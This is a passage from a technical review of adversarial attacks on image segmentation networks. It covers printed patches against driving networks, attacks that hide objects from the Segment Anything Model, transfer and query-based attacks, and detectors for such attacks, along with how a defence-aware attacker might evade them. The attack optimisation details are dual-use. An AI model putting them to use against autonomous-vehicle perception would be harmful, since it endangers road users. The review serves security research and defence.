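For the real-world test, Rossolini and colleagues collected 1,000 images by driving through their city with a dashboard camera. They used these to optimise a patch against ICNet, printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster and filmed it from an approaching car. Unlike a random poster, it changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, and the effect grew as the car came closer. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels.

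The researchers measured the damage by covering the poster with white pixels in each frame and running ICNet again. In the earlier frames, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster had different labels in the two versions. This method needs no hand-annotated street images, but it doesn't count mistakes that ICNet makes in both versions. The test shows that a printed patch can cause local errors, but testing one poster on one network in one location can't show the worst that a printed patch could do.

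Kontár and Horváth attacked an easier target, a small U-Net that distinguishes only cubes, spheres, cylinders and background. In rendered images, a patch on the object changed 95% of the output pixels as intended. They then optimised a patch on rendered scenes with varied camera angles, distances and lighting, printed it and attached it to a real cylinder. The network labelled the cylinder as a cube. They show one randomly selected photograph and say a more thorough study is needed.

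The attack was direct because this patch sat on the object it was meant to disguise. It is evidence that a printed pattern can change the class of a whole object, but not that it can do so when placed away from the object.

### Why the effect shrinks outside the image file

Attackers lose exact control over a patch's alignment once they move beyond digital image files. On Cityscapes images, Nesti and colleagues got the strongest effect from patches optimised at one fixed position without random transformations. In the simulator, those patches did no more harm than random ones. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise notes that noise made for one image doesn't carry over to images taken from other angles or in other light.

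How much of the image a physical patch covers also depends on distance and perspective. In the simulator, larger patches did more damage in every scene. The printed poster had an area of 2 square metres, compared with 28 for the simulated billboard. Some of the difference between the simulator and street results may therefore come from size rather than printing.

A camera can fail to capture a patch's fine detail. In their supplementary material (2022), Nesti and colleagues kept the billboard's size fixed and varied the number of pixels in the patch. When the patch had too many, several fell into one camera pixel and the optimisation lost its effect. Using too few gave the attacker too little freedom in designing the patch. The team chose a resolution of 150 by 300 pixels.

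Printing and photography smooth out noisy patterns as well. The attacker can prepare for this by adding a penalty for differences between neighbouring patch pixels:

$$L_S=\sum_{i,j}\big[(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2\big]$$

Nesti and colleagues found this penalty crucial for real-world use. They also defined a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, but gave it a weight of zero because they saw no strict need for it. They expect patches optimised on Cityscapes to be less effective outdoors, because the patches' brightness and colours don't fit the scene and real shadows fall across them.

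Together, the experiments give good evidence that patches lose strength outside the image file, but they don't measure how much strength is lost at each step. The networks in the simulator had extra training on its images and started from a lower mIoU, the simulator results count the patch's own pixels, and the street test uses a different measure. Practical limits also played a part. Rossolini and colleagues mention the cost of printing on a large rigid surface and the difficulty of finding a suitable street corner without traffic, so a better-funded attacker might produce a more effective poster.

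### The conflicting results for PSPNet

Mirsky found PSPNet the least susceptible of four architectures, whereas Nakka and Salzmann found it highly sensitive to noise 100 pixels away from the target. Nesti and colleagues' tests support the second result. With clipping, a patch optimised for PSPNet reduced its mIoU on Cityscapes to 0.23, the lowest of four networks, and its predictions were "completely ruined". Patches optimised for the other three networks left PSPNet's mIoU between 0.67 and 0.69.

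Much of the conflict may arise because the studies compared PSPNet with different networks. Nakka and Salzmann compared it with a plain FCN, which has no context module, and Nesti and colleagues compared it with three fast driving networks. Mirsky instead compared it with FPN, Unet++ and Linknet, which all use shortcuts between early and late layers to combine information at several scales. Mirsky suggests that these shortcuts also help the patch affect distant parts of the output. PSPNet could be more vulnerable than a plain FCN but less vulnerable than Unet++, in which case all three studies would be right.

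Nakka and Salzmann's distance test modestly supports this explanation. U-Net, the predecessor of Unet++, was at least as vulnerable as PSPNet at distances of 100 pixels or more, but the evidence is limited because their U-Net was inaccurate even on clean images.

Patch size could also contribute. PSPNet averages features over large areas, and a small patch makes up only a small part of each average. Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch did far less damage to PSPNet when it covered 2.3% of the image than when it covered 9%, and many of Mirsky's patches were nearer the smaller size. But Nesti and colleagues did severe damage with patches covering about 3.8% of the image, and without clipping, Mirsky's patches could compensate for their small area with extreme values.

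The networks also differed in training. Nakka and Salzmann used publicly available PSPNets trained on Cityscapes, as did Nesti and colleagues. Mirsky trained new ones on CamVid, keeping the encoders' weights fixed and using a different loss. The three-minute limit on each attack adds another uncertainty, since a network that takes longer to attack would look more robust than it is.

The missing clipping makes attacks on every network easier, so it alone can't explain why PSPNet did well in Mirsky's test. It could still change the ranking if some architectures pass on extreme values better than others. Separating these explanations would require training a plain FCN, PSPNet and Unet++ with the same encoder and data, then attacking all three with clipped patches of several sizes until the attacks stop improving.

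## Tests on models the attacker cannot inspect

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker computed the perturbation from the victim network's gradients. An attacker without the weights must use a surrogate model or query the victim network.

The most direct attempt at a region-specific attack under these conditions targets the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta introduced in 2023. SAM outlines whatever the user clicks on but assigns no classes. In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) tried to hide an object from SAM wherever the user clicks within a chosen rectangle.

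### Hiding an object from any click

SAM's image encoder, a transformer, turns the picture into features, and a prompt encoder does the same for the click. A decoder combines the two and gives every pixel a score. Pixels with a score above zero form the mask, which is SAM's outline of the object.

An earlier attack, Attack-SAM, assumed that the attacker knows the exact point the user will click. It pushes the scores down to −10, a typical value outside the mask. Shen and colleagues average the same loss over a grid *P* of *m* by *n* clicks spread evenly over the rectangle:

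$$L(\delta)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{p\in P}\big\|\max\big(S(p,\,x+\delta),\,-10\big)+10\big\|_2^2$$

$S(p, x+\delta)$ contains the scores of all pixels when the user clicks at *p* on the altered image. A pixel with a score of 5 adds 225 to the sum, a pixel with a score of −4 adds 36, and a pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. As with the confidence thresholds in the pedestrian attacks, pixels that already have the result the attacker wants no longer drive the optimisation. The attacker minimises the loss with PGD.

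Here the target region is a rectangle that limits only where the user may click. The loss covers every pixel of the resulting mask, including any part of the object outside the rectangle.

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on 200 random images from SA-1B, the dataset released with SAM. The rectangle was a third of the image's width and height. In each image they chose one random point in the rectangle, which was unlikely to fall on a grid point. They clicked it before and after the attack and calculated the overlap between the two masks. The mIoU is the average overlap across the images, so a low value means a successful attack.

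The table gives the mIoU in percent. The attacker computed all the noise on ViT-B, which has 91 million parameters and is the smallest of the three original SAM models. The largest, ViT-H, has 636 million.

| Attack and model tested | Limit of 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click, ViT-B (white-box) | 20.56 | 10.48 | 4.28 | 3.69 |
| Grid of clicks, ViT-B (white-box) | 2.99 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
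| One click, ViT-H | 59.58 | 48.49 | 43.95 | 32.47 |
| Grid of clicks, ViT-H | 46.32 | 43.32 | 40.75 | 31.64 |
| Grid with frequency changes, ViT-H | 45.01 | 17.70 | 9.34 | 11.43 |

When the attacker had the model's weights, noise of at most 2 levels on the 0–255 scale almost eliminated the overlap with the clean mask. The one-click attack, aimed at the centre of the rectangle, left an overlap of 20.56%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that Attack-SAM was not designed for this task. The difference in overlap nearly disappears at higher noise limits, so strong noise aimed at one point also affects clicks around it.

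A low IoU can come from an empty mask or from one that is much too large. If the object fills the rectangle and the attacked mask spreads over the whole picture, the IoU is only about 11%, because the rectangle covers a ninth of the image. The user can't isolate the object in either case, but a program that only checks whether SAM found something there would treat the two masks differently.

### Changing the model

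The grid attack loses most of its strength when the victim is ViT-H. At 2 levels, the overlap rises from 2.99% to 46.32%, and even at 16 levels it is 31.64%. Shen and colleagues therefore vary the image's frequencies during the optimisation, a method that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. Each PGD step works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the clean image and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns.
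2. Multiply the strength of each pattern by its own random factor between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ.
3. Transform the result back into an image, add the current perturbation and compute the gradient of the grid loss.
4. Repeat this for several random versions and average the resulting steps.

The idea is that different SAM models rely on different frequencies, so the random versions imitate models the attacker doesn't have. With ρ = 0.1 and a limit of 8 levels, the overlap fell to 9.34% on ViT-H and 4.40% on the middle-sized ViT-L. At 2 levels the method made almost no difference, so a transferred attack needs more noise than a white-box one.

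It's less clear that the frequency changes cause the improvement. At a limit of 4 levels, the plain grid attack left an overlap of 43.32% on ViT-H. With ρ = 0.01, which changes each frequency by at most 1%, the overlap fell to 19.32%, and the best value of ρ lowered it only to 17.70%. Most of the gain may therefore come from the added random noise or from averaging several gradients, which Shen and colleagues did not test separately.

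They also tested the noise on models derived from SAM or built for the same task. The values are again the mIoU in percent, rounded to one decimal place, with ρ = 0.1:

| Model tested | Limit of 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM (B) | 51.6 | 21.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| HQ-SAM (L) | 69.3 | 36.3 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
| HQ-SAM (H) | 71.0 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 37.1 |
| MobileSAM | 72.9 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
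| Fast-SAM (X) | 67.5 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| Fast-SAM (S) | 40.1 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.4 |

The attack clearly transfers to HQ-SAM, a refinement of SAM, and transfers best to the B version, whose encoder is the same size as the attacker's. MobileSAM keeps more than half of the overlap at every limit.

The EfficientSAM rows are weak evidence that the attack works, although they look like its greatest success. Raising the noise limit eightfold lowered the overlap by at most one percentage point. One would expect a larger effect if the noise were causing the low overlap. EfficientSAM's masks may differ from the reference masks even without an attack, and Shen and colleagues report no results for clean images or random noise that would settle this.

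Finally, Shen and colleagues uploaded attacked images to Meta's public SAM website. The site's interface ruled out a large test, so they hand-picked a few images. Only some clicks in the rectangle produced the intended failure. They conclude that the online service was more robust than their local models, and suggest that it may process uploaded images or use countermeasures. The test shows that the attack can work on a deployed service, but it provides no success rate.

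### Clicks outside the rectangle

The loss covers only clicks inside the rectangle and has no preservation term, so it does not penalize the attack if SAM also fails everywhere else. Damage elsewhere is plausible because the noise can cover the whole image, and SAM's decoder uses the features of that image for every click.

Shen and colleagues show a picture in which SAM no longer outlines a corgi but still outlines objects outside the rectangle. They state that the attack does not affect areas outside the rectangle, but they did not measure this. All their scores come from clicks inside the rectangle, so a perturbation that disabled SAM across the whole picture would score just as well as one that hid only the corgi.

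One could easily make the missing measurement by clicking on points outside the rectangle in each image, before and after the attack, and reporting the overlap of those masks as well. During the optimisation, a preservation term could penalise any change in the masks from the same clicks. The term would probably weaken the attack, as preservation did in the experiments with pedestrians, and perhaps more so on a model that the attacker can't inspect.

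### The Region-Guided Attack

*Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) describes a method that tries to spoil SAM's masks throughout the picture by splitting large segments and enlarging small ones. The method has a similar name, but the attacker does not choose a region.

The attacker first runs SAM on the clean image and uses the resulting segments to paint a guidance map. Large segments become squares of random colours, with sides a tenth of the image's shorter side, and small segments expand into their surroundings. PGD then alters the image so that its encoder features become less similar to those of the original and more similar to those of the map. The attacker doesn't need to assume anything about clicks, because the attack acts on the features before SAM uses the prompt.

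Liu and colleagues computed the noise on SAM-B, another name for the ViT-B model, with a limit of 8 levels. They compared the results with the reference masks of 1,000 images, almost 99,000 masks in all. The table gives the mIoU in percent:

| Attack | SAM-B (white-box) | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many clicks over the whole image | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 38.13 |
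| Region-Guided Attack | 26.64 | 28.63 | 30.98 | 5.32 |

The Region-Guided Attack loses little effectiveness when the attacked model changes from SAM-B to SAM-H. The share of masks with an IoU of 50% or less falls from 72.08% to 67.38%. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Shen and colleagues, who scored one click per image against SAM's own clean mask.

FastSAM's mIoU was only 38.13% even under the many-click attack, which barely affected SAM-H. As with EfficientSAM, there is no score for clean images, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the attack and how much from FastSAM's ordinary disagreement with the reference masks.

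Random image transformations improved transfer much more than the guidance map did. With the map and momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, SAM-H still had an mIoU of 73.89%. When Liu and colleagues also shifted, rotated and rescaled the image at random during the optimisation, the mIoU fell to 38.11%. In the same series of tests, it was 31.15% under the complete attack and 33.22% without the map. The map had a larger effect on the worst failures, raising the share of SAM-H masks with an IoU of 10% or less from 36.76% to 48.81%.

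This is useful to an attacker with a chosen region, because random shifts and rotations could also be added to the click-grid attack, though neither study tried the combination. Liu and colleagues also attacked Meta's website at a limit of 4 levels, using clicks, boxes and SAM's automatic mode, but they show only example pictures of the results.

Both studies attacked the first generation of SAM and models closely related to it, so their figures may not hold for later versions. The 2026 attack described earlier, on models that segment whatever a user names, shows that newer promptable models are also vulnerable to faint noise. But it damages the whole output, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could hide one object and leave the others intact.

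### Why noise transfers poorly between class-labelling networks

Networks that assign class labels pose a further problem, because the attacker may want to produce a particular wrong label as well as remove the right one. Metzen and colleagues' test on PSPNet showed that an attack transferred between networks can damage the output overall without giving the attacker control over it.

*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) offers one explanation for poor transfer. A segmentation network tends to compute very similar features for separate objects of the same class, such as three cars in a street. Noise that works on one car is then largely repeated on the others, so the perturbation is less varied and less likely to work on another network. The FSPGD attack therefore makes the features of such objects less alike and moves them away from their values on the clean image.

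*SegTrans* points to differences in how networks use context. Noise can depend too heavily on the areas important to the surrogate's predictions, and the victim can use an object's surroundings to correct a mistake. The attack did more damage when the researchers removed the background from the images, which supports this explanation.

The results in *SegTrans* also show how much depends on the choice of surrogate. In the following tests, the attacker computed the noise on an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a limit of 8 levels. The images come from PASCAL VOC:

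| Victim | Backbone | mIoU without attack | mIoU with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (the surrogate itself) | ResNet-50 | 58.9% | 1.2% |
| PSPNet | ResNet-50 | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepLabV3+ | ResNet-50 | 71.3% | 2.3% |
| FCN | MobileNet | 53.0% | 10.6% |
| PSPNet | ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepLabV3+ | ResNet-101 | 75.6% | 13.0% |
| PSPNet | MobileNet | 66.6% | 16.4% |
| DeepLabV3+ | MobileNet | 70.6% | 18.4% |

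The last column is the clean score minus the reported loss. The original table's caption describes the reported values as the remaining mIoU, but this can't be right, since the attack would then hardly have affected the surrogate itself.

Attacks lost almost no effectiveness when the architecture changed but the backbone stayed the same. They lost more when the backbone changed, even when the victim was another FCN. An outsider who correctly guesses which standard backbone a product uses may therefore do nearly as much damage as an attacker with white-box access. This threat is more serious than the common claim that attacks transfer poorly suggests, but it is a threat of overall damage. *SegTrans* selects random rectangles to compute its gradients, not to limit where the labels change, and doesn't measure whether labels outside a target region are preserved.

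Part of the advantage of *SegTrans* over older attacks may also come from stronger noise. With the FCN surrogate and a DeepLabV3+ victim on ResNet-101, *SegTrans* lowered the mIoU by 62.6 points, while plain PGD lowered it by 37.9. Both attacks respected the limit of 8 levels, but the reported image quality implies a root-mean-square change of about 7.5 levels for *SegTrans* on these images and 3.3 for PGD. A comparison at equal average noise would show how much the random rectangles contribute.

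### Patches made for other networks

Patches trained on a single network transfer much worse. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* trains one patch on each of seven networks and tests every patch on all seven. The networks are three sizes of PIDNet, two versions of BiSeNet, ICNet and SegFormer. Each patch covers 200 by 200 pixels at the centre of a Cityscapes image, or 1.9% of its area. The attack is meant to cause errors anywhere in the image rather than in a target region.

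The patches lowered the mIoU of the networks they were made for by between 0.035 (ICNet) and 0.385 (BiSeNetV2) compared with a patch of random colours. On other networks, the largest drop was 0.0023. Even the three PIDNets, which share a design, were almost unaffected by one another's patches. Some transferred patches lowered the mIoU slightly less than random colours did.

Mirsky's transferred patches succeeded in 11% to 37% of attacks, but they had no limit on pixel values and were tested on a different task. The patches in *Cross-Model Transferability* used only valid colours, so their failure is more relevant to printed patches.

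In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a patch of the same size on two networks, SegFormer and PIDNet-S. They started with SegFormer alone, because they expected transformers to be easier to disrupt, and then added PIDNet-S. Since the two networks' gradients can push the patch in different directions, the loss includes an extra term that favors changes consistent with both. They placed the patch where SegFormer's predictions were least certain, which on Cityscapes was on or near poles.

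The table gives the mIoU under four kinds of patch for the four networks not used in the training. The third column is for the patch that *Cross-Model Transferability* trained on PIDNet-S.

| Victim | Random colours | Trained on PIDNet-S alone | OmniPatch at the centre | OmniPatch near poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
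| BiSeNetV1 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.669 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 |

On PIDNet-S, which the attacker could inspect, the patch near poles lowered the mIoU by 0.135 compared with random colours. It was about as effective on the other PIDNet models, lowering the mIoU by 0.123 on PIDNet-M and 0.147 on PIDNet-L. On the two BiSeNets, the drops were about half as large, at 0.065 and 0.081.

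Much of this gain comes from the patch's position. At the centre of the image, where the older patch also sat, OmniPatch lowered the mIoU of the four unseen networks by only about 0.04. That is still far more than the older patch achieved, so training on two networks evidently helps. The larger drops near poles are harder to interpret, because any object stuck over a pole hides part of a thin, difficult class. Only a random patch in the same position could show how much harm the covering does by itself. The scores for random colours are almost the same as those for centred patches in the earlier study, which suggests that Aggarwal and colleagues placed their random patches at the centre too.

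OmniPatch also aims to damage the segmentation as a whole. The attacker positions the patch according to the scene but does not choose where the labels should change. Aggarwal and colleagues report example outputs in which the errors lie around the patch. They did no physical tests and describe the patch as conspicuous.

### Searching with label maps alone

*SegPAR* needs no surrogate because its search uses the victim model's outputs. The attacker sends up to 1,000 altered versions of an image and receives only a label map for each, without probabilities. The method changes up to about 5% of the pixels in each class's area, setting each of their colour channels to 0 or 255. For the pedestrian of 8,192 pixels in the earlier example, that would be at most about 410 conspicuously coloured pixels.

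For each class *k*, whose pixels in the original label map form the set $C_k$, a program that learns by trial and error chooses pixels within $C_k$ and receives a reward proportional to

$$\sum_{i\in C_k}\big(\hat d_i-d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the label of pixel *i* already differs from its label in the clean image, and 0 otherwise. $\hat d_i$ is the same quantity after the new change. Suppose a change gives 50 more car pixels a wrong label but returns 20 others to "car". The reward is then proportional to 30. A simpler reward that counted every changed label would give 70 and so encourage the program to restore correct labels.

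Although the reward looks only at one class's area, the attack runs on all classes at once to reduce the overall mIoU. The following results are for 100 Cityscapes images:

| Victim | mIoU without attack | mIoU with attack | Pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.057 | 3.5% |
| DeepLabV3 | 0.798 | 0.101 | 3.3% |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 0.802 | 0.341 | 4.0% |
| SETR (transformer) | 0.780 | 0.481 | 3.9% |

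The attacker starts a new search for every victim, so these differences do not reflect a loss of transfer, but they do show that the method's success depends on the type of network. Both transformers withstood the scattered pixels better than the convolutional networks, whereas SegFormer was the more vulnerable type when Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues confined white-box noise to a small square. Transformers may tolerate isolated altered pixels well, or the search may need more than 1,000 queries to find their weak points.

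*SegPAR* also compares favourably with some white-box attacks that alter few pixels, but the budgets differed. The white-box attacks had 200 gradient steps for each permitted share of pixels, while *SegPAR* could use up to 1,000 queries. Needing so many queries also limits who could use *SegPAR*, because someone can upload many versions of a photograph to an online service, but a street scene in front of a moving car would change long before the search finished.

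Of the methods tested on class-labelling networks, this one comes closest to a region-specific attack without the victim's weights. On DeepLabV3, scores for people, riders, traffic signs and traffic lights fell sharply within about 200 queries. An attacker interested only in people could base the search on that class's score alone and subtract a penalty for every label that changes elsewhere. The attacker can calculate both from the victim's label map. *SegPAR* doesn't include this test, so its results don't show how many queries such an attack would need or how much of the remaining output it would preserve.

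## Tests of methods that detect an attack

A car that could detect an attacked image could slow down or discard the frame. Detectors for segmentation networks check the labels, the network's internal features or its confidence for traces of a perturbation. Many published tests use attacks that replace the whole label map, which are easier to detect than region-specific attacks.

### Three tasks and one measure

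A detector can flag an image as attacked, find the pixels the attacker altered, or find the pixels the network mislabelled. If a sticker on a building makes a car's network miss a pedestrian, the altered pixels are on the building and the mislabelled ones are on the pedestrian, whom the car has to avoid. Nakka and Salzmann point out that the mislabelled pixels are harder to find than the altered ones, because an indirect attack doesn't change their values.

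Most studies score detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector gives each image a suspicion score *s* and raises an alarm above some threshold. The curve plots the share of attacked images that trigger the alarm against the share of clean images that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half:

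$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s_{\text{attacked}}>s_{\text{clean}}\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(s_{\text{attacked}}=s_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates attacked images from clean ones. A value of 0 means that the detector rates every attacked image as more normal than every clean one.

AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a usable threshold would cause. A detector that flags 5% of clean frames would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per second in a car whose camera records 30 frames per second.

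### Do overlapping crops agree?

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed a detector that compares the labels of overlapping crops. An attacker usually optimises the noise for the complete image, so it may work less well when the network processes only part of that image. The check runs as follows:

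1. Cut a random square out of the image, 512 pixels wide in the main tests.
2. Cut out a second square of the same size, shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
3. Run the network on each square separately.
4. Compute the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the area that the squares share.
5. Repeat this for up to 50 pairs and average the results.
6. Raise an alarm if the average falls below the lowest value found on a set of clean images.

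Xiao and colleagues tested the check on Cityscapes and BDD100K with two attack methods, DAG and Houdini. The attacks were meant to turn the whole label map into a picture of Hello Kitty, a single class, a street without cars or another fixed pattern. The AUROC was at least 98% in every test with five or more pairs of fixed-size crops.

They also ran a defence-aware attack. At each step, the attacker optimised the noise on the whole image and on a fresh set of random crops, so that each crop would produce its own part of the false map. The attack ran for up to 300 steps, about three times the usual number. Its root-mean-square noise limit was 0.06 of the pixel range (about 15 levels). With 50 pairs of crops, the AUROC stayed at 97% or more in all but one test, where it was 93%.

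A simpler detector, which blurs the image and checks whether the labels change, failed the same kind of test. In one series on BDD100K with the car-free street as the target, a defence-aware attack lowered the blurring detector's AUROC from 100% to 0%, but lowered the crop check's only from 100% to 99%.

The defence-aware test is good evidence that the check detects attacks that replace the whole map within these noise and step limits, but much weaker evidence that it detects region-specific attacks, which need far fewer false labels. The check also takes a lot of computation, because 50 pairs of crops require 100 runs of the network for every image.

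### Does an image rebuilt from the labels match the input?

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network, a generator, to create a new street scene from the label map. If the labels are right, the new scene should resemble the original. If an attack has turned the map into something else, the new scene will look very different.

The colours and textures of the two images never match exactly, even for a clean image, so Lis and colleagues compare edges. They describe each image by the directions of the edges in its small cells (histograms of oriented gradients) and measure the distance between the two descriptions. A logistic regression, trained on 80% of the clean and attacked images, uses this distance to classify an image as clean or attacked.

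They tested the detector on the other 20% with the same two attack methods. One target map contained a single class, and the other shifted every label by a fixed number, so again the attack changed the whole map. The AUROC was 98% to 100% on Cityscapes and 90% to 100% on BDD100K, although the generator had been trained only on Cityscapes. For each image, the detector runs the segmentation network once and the generator once.

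Lis and colleagues argue that their comparison is hard to attack because it has no usable gradient, unlike a neural network trained to do the same job. They do not report testing this with a defence-aware attack. An attacker can often replace a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation and optimise against that, which weakens the argument.

### How typical are the internal features?

Nakka and Salzmann designed their detector for attacks that change only part of the map. It uses the features inside the segmentation network and measures how far they are from the features of clean images. For position *j* in layer ℓ, the score is

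$$C(X_j^\ell)=\max_{c}\;-\big(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\,\big(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)$$

Here $X_j^\ell$ is the list of feature values at that position, $\mu_c^\ell$ is the average list for class *c* in clean training images, and $\Sigma_\ell$ is the layer's covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which describes how the features normally vary around those averages. The product is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the normal variation. For a feature uncorrelated with the others, a deviation of 4 adds 4 to the squared distance if the feature's standard deviation is 2, and 64 if it is 0.5.

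The maximum selects the closest class. A score near zero means that the features are typical of some class, and a strongly negative score means that they fit none. Nakka and Salzmann collect these scores from five to seven layers, depending on the network, and combine them into a pixel score:

$$\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,C(X_j^\ell)$$

A logistic regression learns the weights $\alpha_\ell$ from examples of fooled and unfooled pixels. To judge the whole image, the method adds up the scores of all positions in each layer and trains a second logistic regression on the sums.

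The preprint's supplement shows which class is closest to the features at each position. In a clean image, this class mostly matches the predicted label, but in an attacked image it moves towards the attacker's label in the final layers. In the context modules of PSPNet and PSANet, the features fit no class well, and the closest class is often completely wrong. An attack from a distance has to pass through these modules, so they are a plausible place to try to detect it.

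### The three detectors on local attacks

Nakka and Salzmann compared the three detectors on Cityscapes. The first attack in the table alters the whole image to change every label. The second also aims to change every label, but uses one universal patch covering 2.3% of the image. The others hide vehicles and people by altering either all static pixels or only the most useful blocks, as in their earlier experiments. The last three columns give the image-level AUROC.

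| Network and attack | Labels changed | Crop agreement | Re-synthesis | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSANet, whole image | 92% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PSANet, universal patch | 60% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PSANet, all static pixels | 12% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| PSANet, selected blocks | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| PSPNet, selected blocks | 11% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DANet, selected blocks | 43% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
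| FCN, selected blocks | 1.7% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

When the attacker altered only selected blocks on PSANet, the crop check did no better than chance, while re-synthesis reached 0.82 and the feature detector reached 1.00. The 43% for DANet is probably a mistake, because altering all static pixels changed only 13% of its labels, and the supplement gives 5% to 12% for the selected blocks.

Nakka and Salzmann attribute the failures to the large part of the map that stays normal. The crop check averages over the image. Suppose each pair of crops from a clean image has an mIoU of 0.80, and an attack lowers this to 0.40 in five of the 50 pairs. The average then falls only to 0.76, which could easily lie within the range of clean images. Even a pair that includes the target may show nothing unusual, because the predictions for the two crops differ on a car only if the noise hides it in one crop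 but not the other.

Re-synthesis has a similar problem, because the generator repaints most of the street correctly and the detector adds up the differences over the whole picture. The nearest-background rule also helps the attacker, since the rebuilt scene is still a plausible street. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) mentions other attacks that keep the false labels consistent with the scene to fool such detectors.

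The supplement supports this explanation for re-synthesis. On PSPNet, universal patches of four sizes changed 3%, 10%, 27% and 84% of the labels. The corresponding AUROCs for re-synthesis were 0.55, 0.70, 0.89 and 1.00.

The share of changed labels can't fully explain how well the crop check detects attacks. In two attacks on PSPNet with noise on all static pixels, the check's AUROC was 0.52 when the largest change averaged 0.05 of the pixel range and 0.88 when it averaged 0.20, yet both attacks changed 14% of the labels. This may be because the attacker optimised the preservation term on the full image. When the network processes a crop, strong noise may disturb background labels that it left intact in the full image. A local attack with weak noise would avoid this.

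### How far to trust the feature detector

The feature detector clearly did best in this comparison, but it had the advantage of a logistic regression that learned from attacked images how to weight several layers. The other two methods each reduced the image to a single number. Nakka and Salzmann do not report training the detector on one kind of attack and testing it on another, so its performance against an unfamiliar attack is unknown.

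The test set was also small. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. If they split the 150 images with large vehicles this way, the results for the hiding attacks come from about 30 clean images and their attacked versions. Even with no false alarms among 30 clean images, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

The supplement also reports weaker results. When the attacker altered 5% of the static area instead of 25%, the detector's AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.73 on FCN, from 0.99 to 0.85 on DANet and from 1.00 to 0.94 on PSANet, but stayed at 0.98 or higher on PSPNet. With the faintest noise on all static pixels, the AUROC was as low as 0.58 on FCN and 0.64 on DANet.

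Those last two attacks, which the detector missed, changed only 1% to 2% of the labels and mostly failed to hide their targets. The detector might also miss a successful attack on a small target, since completely hiding the single pedestrian in the earlier example would change only 1.6% of the labels. However, it reached 1.00 on PSPNet and PSANet even when only 3% or 4% of the labels had changed, so it can detect some small changes. A test with small, successfully hidden targets would show whether it detects such attacks, but all the hiding attacks used images with large vehicles.

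Nakka and Salzmann report no defence-aware attack in the paper or its supplement. An attacker with the network's weights could compute the gradient of the score and add a term that keeps the features typical. The formula makes this easier in one respect, because it finds the closest class separately in every layer without checking whether the layers agree. Features typical of "car" in an early layer and of "road" in a late one would both get a good score. The attacker would mainly have to correct the untypical features in between, and these experiments don't show how effective the attack would be after that.

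### Finding the mislabelled pixels

The crop check and the edge comparison produce one decision per image, while Nakka and Salzmann's detector can also score each pixel. For attacks from selected blocks, the pixel-level AUROC was 0.94 on PSANet, 0.89 on FCN and 0.82 on PSPNet and DANet. Nakka and Salzmann acknowledge that the localisation needs improvement.

Even a detector with the highest of these AUROC values can raise many false alarms, because a small target has few pixels. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the pixels of the hidden pedestrian and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In an image of 512 by 1024 pixels, it flags about 6,550 pixels correctly and 51,600 wrongly, or almost eight wrong pixels for every correct one. A compact block of flagged pixels would still be useful if the false alarms were scattered, but AUROC doesn't measure how flagged pixels are arranged.

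Lis and colleagues built another tool that could suit this task. Their discrepancy network compares the original image, the rebuilt image and the label map, and marks the pixels where they don't match. To train it, they took correct label maps, gave some objects a random wrong class and rebuilt the images from these altered maps. A region-specific attack causes similar errors in the label map.

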